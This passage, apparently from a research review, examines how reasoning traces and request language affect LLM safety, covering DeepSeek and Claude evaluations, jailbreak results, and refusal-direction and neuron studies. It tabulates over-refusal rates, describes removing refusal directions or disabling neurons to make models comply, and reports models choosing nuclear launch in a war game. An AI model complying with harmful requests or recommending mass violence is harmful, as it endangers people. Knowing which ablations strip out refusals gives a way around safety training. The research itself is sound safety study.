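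It also matters whether the judges read the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, without an external filter, R1's safety score on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 58% with the trace hidden and 35% with it included. A trace can contain dangerous details that the final answer leaves out. If the judges in the Chinese–English comparison read R1's traces, some of the increase came from text that many products would not show to the user. That would explain a higher rate for R1 in general, but it would explain the difference between the languages only if English traces contained more harmful material than Chinese ones.

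Ying and colleagues also tested the requests with common jailbreak methods added. In most categories, V3 then gave unsafe answers 95% to 100% of the time. R1's rates were typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. The attacks removed most of R1's language gap by raising the Chinese rate, and V3's rates were too close to 100% to show a gap. The attacks also made V3 less safe than R1, reversing the order found without them. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test used a different collection of 2,232 attack templates and found R1 less safe, with an unsafe rate of 85.9% compared with 36.4% for V3, so which model is safer evidently depends on the attack.

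### DeepSeek in fifty languages

DeepSeek's multilingual test covers many more languages than either of these comparisons. DeepSeek staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions. They then extended the set to 50 languages and 9,330 questions, using the full set for common languages and a sample for less common ones. A language model did the translation, with some human correction, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

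The results are scores rather than unsafe response rates, with 5 points for a safe and relevant answer, 4 for a bare refusal and 0 for an unsafe answer. Without DeepSeek's external risk filter, V3 earned 75.3% of the possible points and R1 earned 74.2%, which at first glance suggests that reasoning made almost no difference to safety across languages.

Comparing with the original Chinese and English questions gives a different result. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the shares of unsafe answers and refusals on those questions for the two languages combined. Applying the same scoring rule to these shares gives the first column of this table.

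| Model | Chinese and English | 50 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.6% | 88.3% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 75.2% | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.8% | 75.3% | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.7% | 74.2% | +0.5 |

V3's safety score was 5.5 points lower across the 50 languages than in Chinese and English, while R1, the reasoning model, scored about the same on both sets. The gap closed because R1 scored 7 points lower than V3 in Chinese and English but only 1 point lower across the 50 languages. If the 50 languages include Chinese and English, as seems likely, R1's loss in the others was even smaller.

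The questions chosen for the less common languages might have been easier or harder than the rest, but the larger set does not seem harder overall, because Claude and GPT-4o scored within a point of their Chinese and English results. V3 is the exception among the four models.

The scoring rule is a more serious limitation, because a model that refused every question would score 80%, the same as one that gave unsafe answers to a fifth of the questions and safe answers to the rest. R1's 74.2% could reflect an unsafe rate from 7% to 26%, and V3's 75.3% a rate from 6% to 25%. On the Chinese and English questions, where the rates are available, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% and V3 to 17.6%. Across the 50 languages, the two models' unsafe rates could differ by that much in either direction.

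DeepSeek also counted the languages in which each model scored below 60%. Without the filter, V3 had one, GPT-4o had two, and R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had none. The difference between V3 and R1 is weak evidence that reasoning helped in V3's worst language, because a rise from 59% to 61% would be enough to produce it. But R1's score did not collapse in any language.

The external filter made far more difference than the choice of model. It checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. With the filter, the 50-language score rose by about 11 points for V3, to 86.5%, and by almost 12 for R1, to 85.9%. Downloadable versions run without such a filter get the lower scores.

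### Why might English change the most?

The simplest explanation is that reasoning training has its largest effect in the languages it uses most. Traces and training problems are mostly in English and, for DeepSeek, Chinese. If the training teaches a model to look for ways to complete a task, refusals should weaken most in those languages. If it teaches the model to check requests for harm, safety should improve most in them. This would explain the large improvement in Grok's English answers and R1's losses in Chinese and English.

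It doesn't explain why R1 lost so much more in English than in Chinese. DeepSeek's safety training may have concentrated on Chinese, the language of its home market, and so protected R1 better in that language. Researchers usually expect low-resource languages to lose the most safety because training covers them weakly, but here the weakly covered language would be English. The small loss across the 50 languages counts against a general rule that weaker coverage leads to larger losses, since safety training probably covers most of those languages less well than English.

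V3 also had more safety to lose in Chinese and English, where it scored higher than it did across the 50 languages. In Shaikh and colleagues' English-only experiment, the phrase "Let's think step by step" similarly reduced safety mainly in the one version of GPT-3 that was fairly safe without it. If this is the main reason, a newer model with strong refusals in Swahili could lose as much safety there as in English. Testing a model with similar starting safety rates in several languages would help to separate this explanation from the effect of the training languages.

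### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic's system cards, which describe the abilities and safety of its new models, allow a cleaner comparison because users could turn "extended thinking" on or off in each of the Claude models compared below. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests in both modes and in several languages. Anthropic ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.6 with a newer set of requests.

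| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off → on | Needless refusals, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.73% → 0.35% | 0.64% → 0.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.41% → 0.60% | 0.43% → 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.08% → 1.06% | 0.12% → 0.02% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55% → 1.05% | 0.33% → 0.20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63% → 1.47% | 0.10% → 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43% → 0.18% | 0.74% → 0.93% |
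| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47% → 0.26% | 0.80% → 0.56% |

The first three rows come from the Opus 4 card and the rest from the Opus 4.6 card, so only comparisons within a row or within a card are reliable. Thinking lowered the rate of harmful answers in all seven models. In six of them it also lowered the rate of needless refusals, though by less than the margin of error in some. Only Opus 4.5 showed the usual trade-off, giving fewer harmful answers but more needless refusals.

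These rates combine all the languages. The Opus 4.6 card also gives separate rates for English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean and Russian, but those combine the two thinking modes. Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 1.40% of the English requests and 2.91% of the Korean ones, which fits the usual pattern of English being safer. Opus 4.6 showed the reverse, with harmful answers to 0.89% of requests in English and between 0.13% and 0.39% in each of the other six languages. English was also the least safe language for Opus 4.5.

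Thinking halves or nearly halves the overall rate in most of these models, and the rate varies by language, but the two sets of totals cannot show whether thinking changes the gap. The next table gives three invented breakdowns of Sonnet 4.5's results that all fit the published totals.

| Assumption | English, off → on | Korean, off → on | Gap, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking removes the same number of points everywhere | 2.0% → 0.8% | 3.5% → 2.3% | 1.5 → 1.5 |
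| Thinking removes the same proportion everywhere | 1.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 2.1% | 1.9 → 1.1 |
| Thinking helps English and does nothing for Korean | 2.4% → 0.4% | 2.9% → 2.9% | 0.5 → 2.5 |

The gap stays the same in the first case, shrinks in the second and grows fivefold in the third. In the third, the remaining languages would have to offset Korean, which they could easily do. Anthropic ran every combination of language and thinking mode to produce these totals, so it could answer the question for its models by publishing seven more numbers for each mode.

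Part of Opus 4.6's safety advantage outside English may come from a greater readiness to refuse. It needlessly refused 0.37% of harmless requests in English, compared with 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi, the two languages in which it gave the fewest harmful answers. Anthropic also suggests that the model strikes a slightly different balance in some languages. A comparison of thinking modes by language would therefore need the rates of both harmful answers and needless refusals.

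Thinking made Haiku 4.5 safer in the multilingual test, but this benefit didn't carry over to a harder, English-only test that Anthropic also gave the models. That test used computer-generated requests, including 5,000 harmful ones for each of 14 topics, with the intent partly disguised. Thinking nearly doubled Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers, from 0.95% to 1.81%, and cut its needless refusals from 7.15% to 4.87%. The effect on harmful answers may have reversed because the requests were harder, or because thinking helped Haiku 4.5 mainly in other languages. The published totals aren't enough to tell which.

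Across Anthropic's seven languages, none of which is as thinly covered as Yoruba or Javanese, Haiku 4.5's rate of harmful answers ranged only from 1.0% to 1.6%. In Akinode and colleagues' test, the same model's rate was 56 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. The two tests used different requests and judges, but such a large difference suggests that Anthropic's selection leaves out the languages where the gap is widest. Even a full breakdown of Anthropic's results by thinking mode would show little about the effect of thinking in those languages.

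Low rates limit what such tests can reveal. Anthropic describes its standard tests as nearly saturated, and halving a rate of 0.4% is too small a change to compare reliably between languages without very large samples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still reports high rates of harmless responses for a newer model, Claude Opus 5. It also reports that the safety instructions on Anthropic's website made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the bare developer interface. A language comparison made through one of these routes may therefore not hold for the other.

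### Stereotypes instead of harmful requests

Tests of social bias offer a way to study thinking and language without relying on refusals. *MBBQ* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) extends an English test of stereotypes to Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. It uses only stereotypes common in all four languages, so that a model doesn't look unbiased in Turkish merely because a question describes an American prejudice. A matching control set measures how well a model handles such questions when no stereotype is involved.

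Some of the tested models were more biased in other languages than in English, and bias differed significantly between languages in all but the most accurate models. This complicates any test of reasoning, because thinking often makes a model more accurate. If thinking helps a model understand a Turkish question instead of guessing, it will give fewer stereotyped answers even if its bias toward the group has not changed. Improvement on both the stereotype questions and the control set suggests better comprehension, while improvement on the stereotype questions alone suggests a change in bias.

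Researchers could measure how thinking affects bias by telling an ordinary model to think step by step, and also by comparing that model with a separate reasoning model. If bias changed in the same way in both comparisons, that would be good evidence that thinking itself affects bias. If only the reasoning model differed, its additional training would be the more likely cause.

However, results on bias are a poor substitute for results on refusal. In *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 and R1 had almost the same score on the original English bias test, 96.7% and 96.6%, but R1 gave harmful answers much more often on DeepSeek's own questions about illegal and dangerous acts. Dutch, Spanish and Turkish also have far more text available for training than Javanese or Yoruba, so a small difference between the four languages would be weak evidence about the languages where refusals fail most often.

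## Why can a safe English thought end in an unsafe answer in another language?

Reasoning models often think in English about requests in other languages, but the thinking trace doesn't settle whether a model refuses. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models treat a Nepali request and its English original differently. The two open models they studied, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma4-12B-it, sometimes identify a request as harmful in an English trace and then answer it anyway in the user's language. ACTR is short for "aligning cross-lingual thoughts and responses", the training method the team proposes as a remedy.

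### Swapping the trace

Two faults could produce this gap. The model might write a less careful trace for a Nepali request, or it might write a good trace and then fail to follow it. To tell these apart, the ACTR team replaced the trace each model had written for the Nepali version of a request with the one it had written for the English version. The model then answered the Nepali request as if it had just written that trace. If poor traces cause the gap, this trace substitution should lower the unsafe response rate towards the English rate.

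The requests came from MultiJail, and GPT-4o was the judge. MultiJail did not originally include Afrikaans or Nepali, so the versions in those two languages lack the benchmark's native-speaker translations.

| Language of the request | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, English request's trace | Gemma4-12B, own trace | Gemma4-12B, English request's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.75% | – | 4.76% | – |
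| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
| Average without English | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

The average fell by 0.06 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 0.42 for Gemma4-12B. With 315 requests in each of six languages, that is a net change of one answer out of 1,890 for Qwen3-8B and eight out of 1,890 for Gemma4-12B. The substitution closed about 1% of Qwen3-8B's gap with English and 12% of Gemma4-12B's.

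The paper also reports an average fall of 0.40 points for Qwen3-8B across seven languages. If English is the seventh, both averages can be right only if the English rate fell by about 2.5 points when one English trace replaced another. That drop would have to be noise, and it would be larger than any change in the table.

Differences between the traces explain very little of the gap in this experiment. Traces may still influence the answers, because the model may have written nearly the same English thoughts about both versions of a request. A more demanding test would insert a trace that plainly refuses, then one that plainly complies, and measure how closely the answers in each language follow the inserted trace.

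### How many failures follow a safe trace?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also classified each trace and answer separately and reported how often a safe trace came before an unsafe answer. The next table converts their MultiJail percentages into numbers of requests out of 315. The "other" columns, obtained by subtraction, count unsafe answers that followed an unsafe or unusable trace.

| Language | Qwen3-8B: unsafe answers | After a safe trace | Other | Gemma4-12B: unsafe answers | After a safe trace | Other |
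|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 1 | 36 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Chinese | 29 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Korean | 47 | 12 | 35 | 26 | 17 | 9 |
| Thai | 42 | 9 | 33 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Afrikaans | 49 | 15 | 34 | 31 | 19 | 12 |
| Bengali | 50 | 18 | 32 | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| Nepali | 87 | 21 | 66 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

In Nepali, 27.62% of Qwen3-8B's answers were unsafe, including 6.67% that followed a safe reasoning trace. Safe traces therefore preceded about a quarter of the unsafe answers, and most of the rest followed an unsafe trace. For Gemma4-12B, safe traces preceded between half and two thirds of the unsafe answers in most languages.

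The mismatch between thought and answer is arguably a minor cause of Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers, but it is a major cause of the gap between English and most of the other languages. Without the mismatched cases, Qwen3-8B has 36 unsafe answers in English and between 32 and 35 in Korean, Thai, Afrikaans and Bengali, so the gap disappears in those four languages. Nepali still has 66. Gemma4-12B gives between 6 and 20 more unsafe answers in each of the other languages than in English, and without the mismatched cases the difference is no more than five.

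The subtraction assumes that the two sets of percentages describe the same answers. The paper also gives the English mismatch rate for Qwen3-8B as both 0.24% and 0.32%, but only 0.32% is possible with 315 requests. It reports a higher mismatch rate of 13.97% for Qwen3-8B in Nepali on AdvBench-X, a translated set of 520 harmful instructions. But the model's non-zero mismatch rates on that test match whole numbers of answers out of 315, not 520, so they may be wrong.

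Together, the counts and the trace substitution strengthen the case for a disconnect. Only 36 unsafe English answers followed a trace that was not safe. When the English traces replaced the Nepali ones, Qwen3-8B still gave 88 unsafe answers in Nepali. Unless many other English traces were also unsafe but ended in a refusal, about 50 of those 88 answers must have followed a safe trace. The same safe traces would then lead to unsafe answers far more often in Nepali than in English. The team could check this by classifying the cases after substitution.

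### The think gap score

As a model writes each token of its answer, its attention mechanism adds up contributions from the text so far, including the request, the trace and the part of the answer already written. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the total comes from the trace, and called the difference between English and another language the think gap score:

think gap score = *R*(English) − *R*(other language)

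*R* is the squared length of the trace's contribution (a list of numbers) divided by the squared length of the contribution from all visible text, averaged over the answer's tokens and the second half of the model's layers. A positive score means the trace contributes relatively less when the model answers in the other language.

Before training, the average score across the six languages was 4.05 for Qwen3-8B and 3.79 for Gemma4-12B. Languages with higher scores generally had more unsafe answers, although the two rankings do not match exactly. Nepali had both the highest score and the most unsafe answers for Qwen3-8B, as did Bengali for Gemma4-12B.

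This is a correlation across six languages, and the cause could run the other way. Refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers. Late in a long answer, the model has more of its own text to draw on, so the trace's share is likely to fall. Unsafe answers could therefore raise the think gap score rather than result from it. Answers would also be longer in languages whose words break into many tokens, with the same effect. Comparing only refusals of similar length would remove much of this problem.

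An appendix gives a mathematical argument that a positive score is associated with weaker safety. It assumes that the trace mainly pushes the model towards safe answers, that everything else is equal between the two languages, and that the model uses the trace less outside English. The experiments need to establish the last assumption, so the proof adds little evidence.

### Switching off selected neurons

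To test for a causal link, the team looked for the parts of the model that carry information from the trace to the answer. They machine-translated 700 harmful requests and ran each one with thinking on and off. While the model wrote its answer, they disabled one "neuron" at a time (here a single row or column of an attention matrix) and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The team called neurons that ranked in the top 3% with thinking on, but not with thinking off, "safety think neurons".

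| Average unsafe response rate on MultiJail | Normal | Random neurons disabled | Selected neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.46% | 15.87% | 31.07% |
| Gemma4-12B | 7.89% | 9.43% | 51.79% |

Disabling the selected neurons doubled Qwen3-8B's rate and raised Gemma4-12B's more than sixfold. It also raised the think gap score by 0.70 on average, while disabling random neurons barely changed the score.

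The random neurons matched the selected ones in number and layer, but not in importance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose the selected neurons because disabling them changes the answer a lot, so we would expect them to have a larger effect than random neurons, whatever they do. A fairer control would disable neurons that matter just as much when thinking is off. The intervention does not seem to damage the model's general abilities, because Gemma4-12B's accuracy on school maths stayed near normal at the 3% threshold and fell only when the team disabled more neurons. Still, the team accepts that some of the neurons may support reasoning in general, not just reasoning about safety.

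The team used the paired runs only to choose neurons. The runs covered the same harmful requests in several languages, with thinking on and off, which is most of what a two-by-two experiment requires.

### Training thoughts and answers to agree

ACTR's training method rewards consistency between a model's reasoning trace and its answer. For each harmful request, the model writes eight reasoning traces, each with an answer, and GPT-4o-mini classifies each trace and each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid. A pair earns 1 point if both parts are safe or both are unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The method compares each reward with the average for the eight, as in the reinforcement learning described earlier, and updates only the selected neurons' parameters. The training requests were in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali.

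The unsafe response rate fell sharply, even in languages outside the training set.

| Language not in the training set | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Gemma4-12B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.75% → 0.63% | 4.76% → 1.27% |
| Swahili | 62.86% → 1.27% | 8.25% → 3.49% |
| Javanese | 12.70% → 0.63% | 10.79% → 8.57% |
| Bulgarian | 11.75% → 0.95% | 10.79% → 5.40% |
| Vietnamese | 6.67% → 2.22% | 7.62% → 5.08% |

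The paper's explanation can't fully account for these results. In English, only one of Qwen3-8B's 37 unsafe answers followed a safe trace, so bringing answers into line with safe traces could have fixed only that one, yet training removed 35. The traces must have become safer, or the model must have stopped following the unsafe ones.

The reward doesn't directly favor either change, because an unsafe trace with an unsafe answer scores as well as a refusal in both. One plausible reason for the changes is that refusing throughout is the easiest way to be consistent, since a plain refusal is easier to classify than a trace that weighs the risks and then plans an answer. The think gap score also roughly halved after training, but if the traces changed too, the drop doesn't show that better use of the trace caused the improvement.

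When the team repeated the training on randomly chosen neurons, Qwen3-8B's average unsafe response rate on MultiJail fell from 15.46% to 1.90%. Training the selected neurons lowered it to 1.63%, so the choice of neurons accounts for very little of the drop.

Training selected neurons rather than random ones greatly reduced needless refusals. On XSTest, the random version of Qwen3-8B refused 52% of safe requests, up from 4.4% before training, while the ACTR version refused 6.4%. The model's odds of refusing a harmful request were 73 times its odds of refusing a safe one before training, 6 times after training random neurons and 125 times after ACTR. Gemma4-12B showed the same pattern. Its random version refused 46.8% of safe requests, while its ACTR version refused 4.8%, the same as before training. Training the selected neurons seems to make the model safer without losing its ability to tell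 harmful requests from safe ones, although the evidence is limited because the comparison used only one random selection per model.

XSTest is in English, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary Swahili questions the trained model refuses. Until someone measures that, the fall from 62.86% to 1.27% is an upper limit on how much Qwen3-8B's judgement in Swahili improved.

### Do languages share one refusal mechanism?

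ACTR's argument depends on a model recognising harm but failing to act on it. Researchers disagree about whether this also happens in models that answer without a trace. Most of their evidence comes from a simple calculation on hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the model:

*r* = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

The result, *r*, is a direction in the model's internal space. Researchers can usually stop refusals by removing it while the model answers, or cause them by adding it.

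Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, applied this to translated requests in 14 languages. Removing the English direction made models comply with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. The directions were also roughly parallel. These results are good evidence that the models refuse through much the same mechanism in all those languages.

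The English direction worked less well in Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Without it, Google's Gemma-2-9B complied with 57% of the harmful Yoruba requests. Adding it cut that to 28%, while in most other languages it cut compliance to zero.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English, and removing the Belarusian refusal direction raised compliance with English requests from 5% to 93%. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

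Removing the Bashkir direction hardly affected English refusals, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably controls refusals in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik. Languages appear to share refusal directions to different degrees, with less sharing where the model rarely refuses.

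*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ACTR, looked for a shared mechanism at a finer scale. The team searched for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that fire together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or where changing the first changes the second. They call these links safety pathways, and found that each of nine other languages shares a small part of its pathways with English.

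Disabling the shared pathways raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe response rate on MultiJail from 43.9% to 79.0%, averaged over languages other than English. Disabling the same number of random pathways raised it by only 0.2 points. Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer to begin with. But disabling a language's complete set of safety pathways raised the rate to 77.4%, slightly less than disabling the shared part alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each pathway simply adds some safety.

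The random control also gave a different result from ACTR's. Fine-tuning random pathways in Qwen3-8B on examples of refusals lowered its unsafe response rate on MultiJail only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while fine-tuning the selected pathways lowered it to 8.3%. Miao and colleagues trained the model to imitate safe answers and changed a different part of it than ACTR did, so their experiment does not contradict ACTR's. But it shows that a small update to random parameters isn't always enough to make Qwen3-8B refuse.

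### Do harmful requests trigger it?

A mechanism that works in every language offers no protection if a harmful request doesn't trigger it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The researchers calculated a harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages and scored each request by how far it moved the model along that direction.

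The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, where 0.5 is chance, even for models that seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models represent harm but fail to act on it.

To test this, they set a new threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. They then added the direction when a request scored above the threshold and removed it when a request scored below. In the low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

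A third of the harmful requests still got no refusal, for reasons that differed by model. In 94% of Gemma-2-9B's remaining failures, the classifier had labelled the request harmless, which looks more like a failure to recognise harm. In 68% of Qwen2.5-7B's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly labelled the request harmful and the researchers had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. Neither result fits the idea that a model needs only a better threshold.

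Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker conclusion for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They measured how much of the English refusal signal survives in each language:

share retained = (*r*(English) · *r*(other)) ÷ (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The share is 100% if harmful requests in the other language move the model as far along the English direction as English ones do, and zero if they don't move it along that direction at all. It was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Llama in Swahili. Rewriting the requests to suit local culture made little difference to most of these figures.

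A small retained share is compatible with the high AUROC that Aziz and colleagues found. Suppose harmful requests score 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 0.8 points above them in Twi, a retained share of 8%. If scores within each Twi group typically vary by only 0.2 points, the two groups barely overlap and the AUROC is close to 1. The model would have a clear signal that is far too weak to cause a refusal, as the threshold explanation predicts.

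This doesn't account for the negative shares. In Amharic, Llama's was −7.4%, so harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. A direction that ranked requests this way would normally have an AUROC below 0.5. The two teams used different requests and chose layers differently. Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English alone and their figures from layer 16 in every model, whereas the other team chose a layer for each model by testing its effect on refusals. Oppong and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the models break Amharic words into many fragments, which may distort the measurement. Their result shows that the English signal is weak or absent at layer 16, but it doesn't rule out a different usable signal there or a usable signal at another layer.

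### What counts as recognising harm?

The choice of harmless requests for comparison may matter more than the choice of model. Wang et al. and Aziz et al. both compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions from a general training set. A model could distinguish the two by topic or a few alarming words, without identifying what the user wants.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on English hidden states and applied it to nine other languages. They tested it once with ordinary instructions as the harmless requests and once with XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. In French, the AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.993, but it fell much further in low-resource languages. The next table compares their results with those of the other two teams, all for Qwen2.5 models of about 7 billion parameters.

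| Measurement | English | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | 89.5% | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| AUROC with ordinary harmless requests (Balani and Panda) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUROC with harmless requests that look harmful (Balani and Panda) | 0.997 | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| English refusal signal retained (Oppong and colleagues) | 100% | −1.1% | −1.2% |

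The model seems to recognise harm in Amharic almost perfectly on the easier comparison, but the probe does little better than chance on the harder one. Much of the apparent recognition may therefore have been a reaction to surface features.

The main doubt about this result is that translation errors may have caused it. XSTest's harmless requests often depend on an English phrase with two meanings, such as "killing" a computer program, and a small translation model may lose the harmless meaning. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and found that Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, yet the AUROC fell about ten times as much in Telugu. But their score counts matching strings of letters, so it would barely change if one wrong word made a harmless request dangerous.

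In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) also used closely matched pairs, made by replacing the harmful phrase in each request with a benign one. They trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages instead of transferring one from English. The AUROC was at least 0.85, including for Swahili, in all but the lowest-resource group. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the later layers. A probe trained in Swahili might do better than one transferred from English because the model represents harm in Swahili along a somewhat different direction. The Swahili probe might also have learned which words tend to appear in the harmful versions.

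Most of these findings are consistent with each other if the fault differs between languages. In Belarusian, the model recognises most harmful requests and uses the same refusal mechanism as in English. In Swahili, it has some information about harm, but the signal is weak along the direction that triggers refusals. In Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, recognition itself seems poor, so a better threshold would help less. "Recognised but not acted on" best describes the languages in the middle, such as Swahili. It also fits Ifebi and colleagues' finding that models comply with many harmful requests in languages where a probe can still detect the harm.

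Weak separation between harmful and harmless requests can't alone explain which languages get unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues attributed the failures outside English to it, but by their own measure of clustering, Llama-3.1-8B separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22). Yet it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

Thinking could in principle make up for poor recognition, because the model can state in an English trace that a request is harmful. The ACTR experiment suggests that this is not enough for Qwen3-8B in Nepali, but the team did not try trace substitution in Swahili, where the model was least safe, or in Amharic or Yoruba. If the main fault in those languages is recognition, substituting the trace from an English request should reduce unsafe answers much more than it did in Nepali or Bengali. If the rate of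 unsafe answers stayed high, the next step would be to measure the refusal signal at the end of the trace and see whether it is already weaker than in English or fades once the model starts answering in the user's language.

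## Does the language of the reasoning change the decision?

The trace-swapping experiment with Nepali requests probably exchanged one English trace for another, since models often reason in English about requests in other languages. Other researchers have kept the request the same and changed the language of the model's reasoning. The largest effect so far comes from a war game, in which a Claude model became far less likely to launch a nuclear strike when it reasoned in Japanese.

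### A nuclear decision in four languages

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models from six developers the role of strategic adviser to a fictional country, Alpha. Alpha competes with Beta for a resource called oranium. In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch), but only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The prompt supplies a history of nine rounds, and the model decides only the tenth and last. A launch guarantees victory by eliminating Beta, which cannot retaliate. The prompt tells the model that its leadership expects to win, and does not mention civilians or ethics.

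In the three scenarios, Alpha is either losing (with 10% of the oranium to Beta's 55%), tied at 30% each, or winning by 55% to 10%. Only a launch can win the game when Alpha is losing, but ordinary military pressure is enough to win when it is ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the English prompt into Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. Touchent ran every combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

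| Launch rate (%), English / Japanese / French / Portuguese | Winning | Tied | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 30 | 90 / 43 / 57 / 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 0 / 0 / 17 | 93 / 17 / 90 / 97 | 97 / 90 / 100 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 33 / 0 / 7 / 20 | 10 / 0 / 27 / 27 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 / 13 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
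| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 / 85 / 68 / 82 | 88 / 97 / 82 / 90 | 93 / 97 / 96 / 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 97 / 100 / 93 | 100 / 93 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 / 100 / 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 93 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 / 97 / 100 / 97 | 100 / 87 / 100 / 97 | 100 / 93 / 100 / 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 / 87 / 100 / 97 | 83 / 93 / 87 / 100 | 100 / 93 / 100 / 100 |

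In the tied and winning scenarios together, the three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 English runs and 5 of 180 Japanese ones. Sonnet accounted for 40 of the 52 English launches. Opus never launched in English in either scenario, so the evidence that Japanese makes it less likely to launch comes from the losing scenario, where its launch rate was 90% in English and 43% in Japanese.

Models sometimes launch more often in other languages than in English. When Gemini Pro 3.1 was winning, it launched less often in Japanese than in English, but its launch rate rose from 53% in English to 100% in both French and Portuguese. Opus launched in 30% of the tied Portuguese runs and in none of the tied English runs.

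The other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent concludes that language matters only if a model already hesitates in English. Four of the five are too close to the 100% ceiling to show much of an effect. Gemini Flash 3 is more informative because it was further from the ceiling. It launched in 79% of the winning runs in English and 85% in Japanese, so it was no more cautious in Japanese.

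### Crossing the request and the reasoning

A Japanese prompt changes both the language the model reads and the language it reasons in. To separate the two effects, Touchent ran a two-by-two experiment on Sonnet in the winning scenario. Each prompt, in English or Japanese, ended with an instruction to write all internal analysis in one of the two languages. The last column of the table is calculated here from the published rates.

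| Language of the request | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese | Effect of Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% (28 of 30) | 37% (11 of 30) | −57 points; odds divided by 24 |
| Japanese | 80% (24 of 30) | 7% (2 of 30) | −73 points; odds divided by 56 |

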